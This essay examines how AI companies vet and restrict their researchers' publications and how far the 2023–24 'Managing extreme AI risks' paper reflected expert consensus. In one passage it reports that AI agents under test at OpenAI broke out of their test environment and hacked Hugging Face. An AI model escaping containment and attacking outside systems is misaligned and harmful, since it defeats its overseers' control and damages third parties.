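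Review of the remaining papers seems to have become stricter. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal experts. Dean also apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's exit, Bloomberg reported, and Google promised to grade executives on diversity goals. None of the changes reported at the time gave employees a right to keep their names on a paper, or required Google to tell readers when it had ordered a name removed.

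Outsiders put pressure on Google as well. Some researchers refused to review its papers, the conference dropped it as a sponsor, and Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Another company might conclude that it should leave its researchers alone, or it might equally decide to step in before there is a draft to leak.

### How typical the case was

Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and he told staff that Google had approved dozens by Gebru and her Google co-authors. Other Google researchers told Simonite that AI papers often cause worry inside the company, but that authors can usually work through their managers' objections. Gebru had expected to be asked for changes, because public relations and policy staff had "watered down" earlier results. An order to withdraw a paper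 or remove names was therefore probably unusual, and much less common than a request to change the wording.

Nobody outside Google knows how many other orders like this it gave. The public heard about this one because Gebru fought it and lost her job. If an author had quietly agreed, the public would not have heard about it. The three papers Dave and Dastin reported on are only the ones they found out about. Google has not published how many papers it reviewed, how many it changed or refused, or how many names it ordered removed, and without these figures outsiders cannot judge its ordinary approval process.

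Simonite could not establish who decided to block the paper, or why. Gebru had been in conflict with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and Google told Simonite that managers held back their feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. Some people suspected a turf war with other teams working on responsible AI. The case therefore can't show that Google would have treated another author of the same text the same way.

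The evidence of a broader pattern is weaker. Google Research employees told Tiku that papers claiming benefits for large language models had not faced the same scrutiny as papers about their shortcomings. Someone familiar with the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. These accounts come from unnamed staff at a tense time, and they describe Google in 2020, not the rules AI companies have adopted since 2024. If the accounts are accurate, Google employees' names were more likely to appear on papers that suited the company.

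In April 2021, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. Bender and colleagues had already partly done this in one sentence of their acknowledgements. The organisers of a much longer paper could likewise state how many contributors had to withdraw their names at an employer's request, without identifying them.

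## Publication approval at AI companies since 2024

Nicholas Carlini, who complained in 2021 that Google's lawyers had changed the wording of his paper, left the company in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined. Much of what outsiders know about publication approval comes from former employees like him and from journalists quoting unnamed staff.

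Staff have described Google DeepMind delaying papers, and researchers there and at OpenAI have found it hard to publish on some subjects. There is less evidence that companies still soften authors' wording. No case like Google's order to remove names from *Stochastic Parrots* seems to have become public since 2024.

### OpenAI

Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. In his last job there, he advised its executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that rivals human intelligence. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave freedom to publish as one of several reasons. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared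 about.

He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies and thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits, but the limits had "become too much" for him. He also worried about bias, which lighter review would not have removed. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and he was sure that his own analysis had been somewhat biased.

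Brundage did not identify any paper that OpenAI had blocked or any sentence it had changed. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Brundage thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several other people for input on drafts, so OpenAI's leaders saw his account early. That makes serious factual errors less likely, but it may also have led him to write more gently.

Some of OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint in late 2025. *Wired* reported that the company had become more "guarded" about publishing research suggesting that AI could be bad for the economy. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that this frustrated at least two people on the economic research team. OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander replied, in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, that the team does rigorous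 analysis, including of where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise". That description doesn't settle whether managers held back particular findings.

The two complaints are not fully independent, because the economic research team had belonged to Brundage's group until shortly before he left, when it moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Both complaints therefore come from one part of the company, where researchers study questions on which OpenAI also lobbies governments. They are weak evidence about how OpenAI treats technical papers, such as one on detecting deception in a model.

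### Google DeepMind

Carlini studies how attackers can make AI systems fail or leak data. He joined Google's Brain research group in 2018, and Google later merged it into DeepMind. He blamed DeepMind's leaders for the harder approval process and praised his day-to-day managers. Carlini wrote that he had managed to keep publishing, which might look easy to outsiders, only by being willing to "force my way through", whatever the rules said. If so, a lab's paper count is a poor measure of how strict its review is, because a determined and well-known researcher can keep publishing while others give up.

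He also wrote that scientific papers should not have "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". This suggests that someone had been asking for such hedging, but he gave no examples and kept his specific complaints inside Google. He was about to join Anthropic, a Google competitor.

Less than a month later, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, in order to protect its lead over competitors. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it had always been committed to advancing research and that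 its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* described the stricter review at DeepMind as applying to papers with information that could interest competitors. A rule about trade secrets would mostly affect papers on how to build better models, since a position paper on safety usually contains no such information. But according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's. That would affect safety research directly. For example, if a university team tested models from several companies for dangerous behaviour, a DeepMind coauthor could have trouble getting the paper approved whether Google's or OpenAI's model did badly.

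### Anthropic, and terms that depend on the person

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written for years about AI risk, agreed on terms with Anthropic before he joined in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI.

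Under these terms, Carlsmith could join a university paper on the general risks of AI without asking anyone, if it carried an affiliation disclaimer. A paper on how companies should write instructions for their models' character would probably need sign-off. He still expected some friction, because informal and social pressure can also restrict what people write. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

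Before joining Anthropic, Carlini also spent more than twenty hours talking to people there about its approach, from co-founders to junior researchers. He came to believe that Anthropic keeps its methods for training the best models private but treats safety research as something to publish, since safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

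Neither man had started work at Anthropic yet, so both were describing what the company had promised them. Both were well known enough to negotiate. Companies compete hard for such people, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) lists "largely freewheeling policies" on what they may post on X among the perks of top researchers. A junior engineer at the same company may have less freedom. If so, a famous company scientist and a junior colleague on the same paper may have needed different permissions to be listed as authors.

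None of these accounts describes Meta, whose rules may differ from those of all three companies.

### Working with outsiders

Company staff have to spend months discussing a joint paper with people outside the company before anyone can approve it. A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 showed that these discussions can be risky for staff. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI asked METR, an independent research organisation, to audit the incident, and Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

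Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two safety colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a corresponding author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of the 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning. All three had started that project before joining OpenAI (rejoining, in Wang's case).

The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its policies and the trust essential to its work, according to CBS News in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said OpenAI told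 her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

According to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. OpenAI has not disclosed the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

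In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". Balesni, who was separately working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, said that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If staff don't know what is allowed, some will probably turn down invitations to write papers with outsiders, and their names will be missing from those papers even though no reviewer refused approval.

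OpenAI's public *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, including about the safety or societal impact of its technology. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But an economist whose managers refuse to approve a paper may be free to complain about the refusal and still have no right to publish the paper.

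Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public, because they worried that findings might reveal trade secrets. OpenAI had been less restrictive with Brundage. When he left, it offered his next project funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and he wrote that it promised not to review the results before publication. Evaluators who work inside a company may see far more confidential material, which could explain the difference.

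Google had no power over Emily Bender, a university academic, when she published *Stochastic Parrots*. But an academic who signs an agreement with an AI company in return for access to an unreleased model may give the company some of the control it already has over its staff.

### Which stages of review have evidence

A draft with a company coauthor might need approval from that coauthor's manager, research leaders, lawyers, security staff and communications staff. No single account describes a paper going through all five reviews. This table shows what the accounts support.

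| Stage | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Balesni checked with his managers before sharing material outside; unclear for papers | Several approvals for a paper, but unclear from whom | Unclear |
| Research leadership | Unclear | Carlini blames leaders for a harder process, but doesn't say that they read each paper | Unclear |
| Lawyers | Unclear | Clear evidence from Google in 2020 and 2021; only a hint from Carlini in 2025 | Unclear |
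| Security | Rules on sensitive information exist; unclear whether security staff check papers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Communications | Unclear | Public relations staff reviewed sensitive topics at Google in 2020; unclear since | Carlsmith keeps communications staff informed; he needs company sign-off for writing about his work |

A stage marked "unclear" may still exist. Brundage's remark about "many different angles" suggests that several departments at OpenAI read drafts, but he didn't name them.

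### Promises not to criticise a former employer

A company can still restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, left without signing.

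Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Later that month, OpenAI said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from it. In June, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics, including restrictive non-disparagement agreements, to stop workers from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered their complaint.

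Former employees of AI companies often appear on safety papers under a university or non-profit affiliation, and readers tend to treat them as independent. Before May 2024, some former OpenAI employees may have been bound by agreements that gave them a financial reason not to criticise the company in print and required them to keep the agreement secret. They couldn't have declared this in a conflict-of-interest statement without breaking the agreement. OpenAI's change to these agreements removed most of the problem there, but readers of earlier papers can't tell which authors were affected.

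### Four effects on a paper

A company's review can delay a paper, prevent publication on a topic, soften a sentence, or keep a person's name off the author list.

The most specific evidence is for delay, because the *Financial Times* reported a rule, the six-month embargo. Brundage also expected to share his findings at quite a different speed after leaving the industry. Delay is a bigger problem for joint papers, since each company with an author may review the draft separately. As a hypothetical example, if four companies each had an 80% chance of clearing a draft within a month and decided independently, the chance of all four clearing it in time would be only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Organisers who want to publish before a summit or a vote may therefore have to leave out the coauthor from the slowest company.

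Some researchers have also said directly that certain topics are hard to publish on. Brundage said so under his own name, while journalists reported the accounts of the DeepMind scientists and some of the economists. None of them identified a paper that outsiders could read and judge, so managers may have had good reasons in some cases. Researchers may also avoid a topic because they expect a refusal, in which case there is no draft to leak.

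Most of the evidence that companies soften sentences in papers comes from the Google examples of 2020 and 2021. Carlini's 2025 remark about legal briefs suggests that the practice continued, but nobody seems to have published a frontier lab's text before and after such changes since then.

*Stochastic Parrots* is still the only well-supported case of names being removed from a paper, although others could easily have stayed hidden. Companies clearly don't block every public position their staff take. For instance, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

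None of this evidence comes from a safety paper written by several competing companies. There seems to be no published first-hand account of company lawyers reviewing such a paper, let alone changing it. Korbak and colleagues were well placed to give one, since they started the 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning, but they mention that paper in their letter without describing any company's review of it. Companies probably reviewed it, given what staff have described elsewhere, but one can only guess whether this changed the text.

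### What company research covers

Another approach is to look for gaps in what companies publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439 generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025. They then compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities.

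Company research increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. Attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false statements by models, and copyright.

Approval pressure would produce a pattern like this. Copyright holders have sued AI companies, so a company's lawyer might well object to a staff paper on how often its model reproduces copyrighted text. A discussion of legal risks was removed from Carlini's earlier paper on a closely related subject during Google's review. A company could find a paper on addictive features just as awkward.

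But the same gaps in published research could appear even if reviewers approved every draft. Companies have unreleased models and the computing power to study them, so it makes sense for their researchers to specialise in studying models before release. They also hire people who already care about this work. Some work on released products may go straight into the product, or into the reports that companies publish alongside new models, and never become a paper. A count of published papers can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't include papers that researchers proposed but managers refused.

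If a topic became rarer at one company soon after that company tightened its rules, while others carried on as before, the timing might suggest that the rules were the cause. The data end in March 2025, just before the *Financial Times* described DeepMind's stricter vetting, so they can't test this well. The best evidence would be the companies' own records of how many drafts on each topic they received, changed and refused.

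### Why companies review papers at all

Even the critics accept some review. Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to have limits, Carlini didn't expect Anthropic to publish how it trains its best models, and Carlsmith accepted that he would learn things he couldn't repeat. A paper can accidentally reveal a trade secret, for instance in a table of computing costs. It can also describe an unfixed security flaw, in which case a short delay protects users as well as the company.

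Companies also review papers because of investors. A company that sells shares, or plans to, can get into legal trouble if its public statements mislead people about its prospects. If five of its senior scientists signed a paper predicting that AI will automate most research within two years, investors could reasonably treat that as information about the business, so a lawyer would want to read the prediction before publication.

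Competition law matters most for papers with authors from several companies. Competitors generally may not agree to hold back a product, even with good intentions, but some safety proposals would require something close to that. Before OpenAI fired them, Korbak and his colleagues were working on cross-company limits on developing AI systems that are hard to monitor. A lawyer could fairly ask whether a joint paper on such limits is research or the beginning of an agreement. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer vague recommendations in joint papers even when they have no bad news to hide.

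Finally, companies worry that readers will think staff speak for them, which is a realistic concern given the press coverage of the 2020 report. An affiliation disclaimer addresses most of this concern, and Carlsmith's terms rely on one.

These reasons justify removing a secret, waiting for a repair, rewording a forecast or adding a disclaimer, but not holding back a result because it makes the company's model look weak, which some researchers told the *Financial Times* had happened at DeepMind. Legitimate and self-serving restrictions can be hard to tell apart, because one reviewer may read a draft for both purposes and an unflattering result may also contain confidential details. A joint paper could help by stating which companies reviewed the text and whether any of them asked for changes to its conclusions, which would not require revealing anything secret.

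## "Managing extreme AI risks": a consensus paper almost without company employees

Researchers can avoid most company review by writing without company employees. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had almost no company employees as coauthors on *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which they called a "short consensus paper". They released it as a preprint on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit.

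"Managing extreme AI risks" argues that AI systems might outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, and that humanity could irreversibly lose control of them. It calls on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also calls on governments to be ready to license the most capable future systems, and to pause their development if worrying abilities appear.

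The 25 authors probably did agree on most of this. The evidence that AI researchers in general agreed with them is much weaker.

### The authors

Going by the first institution listed beside each name, seven authors worked in Canada, seven in the United States, four each in China and Britain, two in Israel and one in Germany. Fifteen of the 25 worked at four universities: five at Berkeley, four at Toronto, and three each at Oxford and Tsinghua. A 2024 University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, described the authors as coming from "the US, China, EU, UK, and other AI powers", though the only one based in the EU was Frank Hutter, a professor at Freiburg.

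Nineteen of the 25 authors were computer scientists. The other six were the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the Chinese social scientists Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao, and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Some of the paper's authors were closer colleagues than their affiliations suggest. According to Tsinghua University, its three authors on the paper all hold posts at its institute for the international governance of AI, which Xue heads. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) claimed five of the authors for the Toronto institute, including one who worked in Vancouver.

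All 24 authors of the preprint stayed on for the *Science* version, although its demands had grown, and Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined them. For example, "Managing extreme AI risks" now called for developers to demonstrate that their systems could not cause harm, and for strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones. Authors with doubts about the first version could have dropped out, so their staying is some evidence of agreement.

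### Invitations, drafting and approval

The paper has no contribution statement, and no author seems to have published an account of who was invited or who declined. Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, probably coordinated the work and did much of the drafting. The best evidence is that their names come last, with asterisks, and that the University of Oxford gave them as the two contacts for interviews.

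If so, the order of names is misleading, because the Turing Award winners Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao come first and the two early-career researchers who did much of the work come last.

The reference list suggests that the organisers may have filled much of the author list with people whose views they already knew. Abbeel, Dragan and Russell of Berkeley had written a paper together in 2017 about switching AI systems off. Bengio and Hadfield had worked on a 2023 paper about international institutions for AI, and David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj on another about harms from AI agents. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had also signed a statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI.

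In a comment under an online copy of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a co-author said he had worked on the paper because it brought together top academics from the West and China "with no participation from industry", and because it was the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do, apart from calls for a pause.

Kahneman died in March 2024, after approving the version that came out of peer review but before the final edits. Replying to Brauner's announcement of the *Science* version, someone on the organisers' side wrote that they had looked into academic norms and concluded that keeping his name was probably standard. The same person recalled that the other authors did not have another round of approval for those edits either. If that is right, most of the 25 authors never approved the exact text that *Science* printed, though the ICMJE rules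 would require such approval in medicine. The edits were probably small, so the missing approval matters more in principle than for the paper's content.

### Academics with company ties

Nine of the 25 disclosed outside interests in the 2024 version. Five had these ties to companies:

| Author | Affiliation on the preprint | Tie to a company |
|---|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Co-founder, president and chief scientist of Covariant, a robotics company; investment partner at AIX Ventures |
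| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems |
| Gillian Hadfield | Toronto | Senior policy adviser at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 |
| Jeff Clune | British Columbia | Advised Google DeepMind |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Joined Google DeepMind after the authors had written the manuscript |

The co-author's phrase "no participation from industry" is accurate only if "industry" means frontier labs. Two authors were senior executives of companies that build AI products, but the preprint lists only their universities. The 2020 report on verifiable claims listed Hadfield under OpenAI, while the preprint three years later listed her as an academic. Hinton worked at Google until May 2023 but isn't among the nine authors who made disclosures.

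These ties raise different concerns. A former adviser knows how a lab works and no longer has to please it. Mobileye's technology chief has an employer to consider, but rules for the most powerful general models might hardly affect the company. Dragan joined Google, one of the companies the authors wanted governments to regulate. She had agreed to the text before then, but it isn't known whether Google reviewed the *Science* version after she joined.

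Authors can also have interests outside business. Krueger had been a research director for a British government task force on AI and joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit, in 2024. Russell told TIME that the authors wanted to offer thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". But two of the preprint's requests, though not unreasonable, would benefit the university researchers who made them. It asks public funders to move a third of their AI budgets to safety and ethics, and regulators to protect academic research from unnecessary bureaucracy.

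### Whether the demands were stronger without lab staff

Bengio and colleagues asked for more than the 2020 report did. That report, which OpenAI and Google employees helped write, began by recommending a task force on auditing. The 2023 preprint sets a minimum share of research spending for safety. It also asks governments to hold developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and to get access to advanced models before release. Google's lawyers would probably not have let an employee sign a paper that told Google how to divide its research budget.

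Licensing is a poorer example. Three months before the preprint, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had OpenAI employees among its authors, also discussed licences for frontier models. It treated them as an option to consider and carried a no-endorsement note, whereas Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments "must be prepared" to license and attached no such note. This suggests that company employees could sign a paper that discussed licensing, but perhaps not one that firmly demanded it.

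The timing may explain much of the difference, since AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2023 and politicians started to worry about it. Russell told TIME that governments were now asking the AI community what to do, and that the paper was an answer. TIME also reported that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in an expert survey from that May.

The firmest-sounding demands also leave a lot unspecified. The preprint does not specify which capabilities are "worrying" enough to justify a pause, or how long a pause should last. Authors who disagreed about those details could all have accepted its sentence about a pause.

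### What the word "consensus" referred to

The claim of consensus became stronger outside the paper. The University of Oxford announced an "expert consensus paper" and wrote that such a large and international group had never before agreed on priorities for policy makers. In its press release, reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the publisher of *Science* instead stressed "a lack of consensus" about how to manage the risks, a phrase from the paper's own abstract. The abstract in the authors' copy of the 2024 version contains both that phrase and "short consensus paper", but the abstract in *Science* drops the latter.

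Both descriptions can be true, because 25 people can agree on a plan while their field has no agreed plan. But a minister who read only Oxford's announcement could easily have thought that the field had agreed on one.

TIME described a group in between, reporting that the authors were endorsing the consensus among AI policy researchers "concerned by extreme risks". This is probably the most accurate account, but it makes the agreement less surprising, since the group excludes researchers who aren't concerned about such risks.

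Journalists also weren't sure what kind of document it was. Mukherjee (2023), in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*, called it a letter. TIME initially did too, then published a correction, but its corrected article still described Abbeel as "signing" the paper. The mistake is understandable, since most authors were in effect endorsing the text by adding their names. Abbeel had declined to sign the earlier open letters, and he told TIME that this text's cautious optimism was closer to his own view. That is good evidence that he agreed with it, and better evidence than his name alone.

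The authors supported the same recommendations for different reasons, and they agreed much less about which danger matters most. In the quotations the University of Oxford sent to journalists, Philip Torr expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms if people were careful, but one of his biggest immediate worries was that governments and companies would use AI to control society. Harari warned of human extinction. Clune thought a breakthrough in self-improving AI could come "any month" (a 2026 interview study of AI researchers examines this possibility in more detail). Russell said the paper called for strict regulation, not voluntary codes written by industry, although the preprint also calls for companies to make their own safety commitments until regulation arrives.

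### What AI researchers thought in October 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how the wider field compared, using survey answers from 2,778 researchers. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, the day the consensus paper's preprint came out, so that paper can hardly have influenced the answers.

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 15% responded. To limit self-selection, they described the topic only vaguely in their invitations. They also offered $50 or an equivalent donation, after a pilot in which people offered payment responded much more often. They checked whether people who didn't respond held different views and found no sign of a large difference, but such checks can't rule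 one out.

Different groups of respondents answered three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

| Wording | Median | Mean | Spread of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% | 19 percentage points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
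| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet respondents gave it higher estimates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording substantially affected the answers to their survey and that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters. The answers are better evidence that researchers disagreed, and that many took the danger seriously, than of how large the danger was.

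Respondents' policy views only partly match those of Bengio and colleagues. 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. However, the survey defined safety research broadly, and respondents who wanted more of it may not have wanted it to receive a third of all research spending. The University of Oxford put safety's share of AI publications at 1–3%, so even doubling or tripling that share would leave it far below a third.

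Respondents were also split on the pace of AI progress. About 35% would have felt most optimistic if it slowed over the next five years, 38% if it sped up, and 27% if it stayed the same. This split makes it hard to believe that the field was united in wanting governments to be ready to stop development. It doesn't show that 38% rejected the paper, because a person could want faster progress and still support a pause after an alarming test result. Grace and colleagues did not ask directly about licensing or legal liability.

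The survey and the paper also had people in common. Brauner helped to produce the paper and was one of the senior authors on the survey, which is the best available check on the paper, so he must have known how divided the field was. The survey's acknowledgements thank Mindermann for help, and Bengio, Clune and Hutter are named among its participants. Three people out of 2,778 can't have changed the results, and the survey team had registered its analysis in advance.

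### Newer surveys

Researchers' opinions may have changed a lot since the 2023 survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace wrote that she had run the survey again in 2024, but the new results were still "coming soon" at the end of October 2025.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a small survey, found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least worried least about catastrophe. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who learn about them, in which case the 25 authors' view should carry more weight than a poll of the field. It could also mean that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

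In the newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts to rank the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. This is a good way to find out what informed people think after hearing each other, but the rounds tend to bring answers together, so agreement at the end isn't comparable with agreement in a single survey. The experts were also not a cross-section of AI researchers, and a ranking of risks can't show whether experts support a particular policy, such as licensing.

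After the first four names, the study lists a very large number of authors alphabetically, which suggests that taking part in the panel could qualify someone for authorship. These names would then show that people had answered the questions, but would be little evidence of whether they agreed with the overall result.

### Objections and replies

Some developers and commentators warned that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because the requirements would affect only companies building the largest and most capable models. He was more worried that companies would weaken the legislation. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies do, and that tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants still open every year. Bengio's reply works for small firms that build modest products,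 but it is weaker for a new company that would need a licence to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. Russell's comparison doesn't help there either, because a frontier licence could cost far more than a cafe's hygiene inspection.

Other critics denied that AI posed an extreme risk. The best-known objections were to the extinction statement of May 2023, which Bengio and Hinton had signed, but also apply to much of this paper. Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected both men but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one".

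Even the field's most famous researchers were divided. Of the paper's three Turing Award winners, Yao won for the theory of computation, while Bengio and Hinton shared their award with Yann LeCun for work that led to modern AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears of extinction and isn't an author. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, also describes the field as divided. It presents this as a sign that AI is an immature science, and contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, it says, would nearly all have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe.

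Bengio made a more modest claim in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), two months after the *Science* paper. He granted that experts may disagree about how likely various outcomes are, but thought they could generally agree that some major risks exist. The survey supports both points, though such agreement is too general to settle whether governments should license AI development.

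Sharkey also complained that attention to extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, for example when police forces and employers use inaccurate or prejudiced systems. Bengio and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that addressing present and future harms was "*not* a question of either/or", since the two often have similar causes and solutions. That is reasonable for laws, because a duty to report incidents can cover both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps with hacking, but money is harder to share. They wanted a third of research budgets to go to "safety and ethical use" but didn't propose how to divide it, so people who cared only about biased hiring software and people who cared only about extinction could both have supported the figure.

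## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus: texts written for a large group

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues presented "Managing extreme AI risks" as the shared view of its 25 authors. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus each name around a hundred people, but much smaller teams wrote them, and most of those named could only comment on drafts.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to prevent that harm. Governments agreed to support it at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. The first full report, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025),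 followed in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

The other document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out of a conference in Singapore. In it, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) listed the research topics they thought most needed work. Bengio helped plan it too. Neither document recommends policies, which made both easier to agree on.

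### Who could change the International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair has the final decision on its scope, its writers and its content, "including wording in the final version". The other participants have narrower roles:

- The writing group drafts the text. The chair appoints its members.
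- Senior advisers, whom the chair also appoints, give the writers direction and advice. Most are well-known academics.
- Members of the Expert Advisory Panel comment on drafts and meet at least twice. Governments and international organisations nominate them.
- The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Its members come mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, with some from Bengio's institute, Mila.

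If panel members can't agree, the chair, Bengio, decides. According to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the panel agreed to these rules, so the governments' nominees accepted that Bengio could overrule them.

In the first full report, Bengio described his power more modestly, saying that the experts writing it "collectively had full discretion over its content". That fits the rules if the writers usually settled questions themselves and he stepped in only when they couldn't, but it isn't clear how often he had to.

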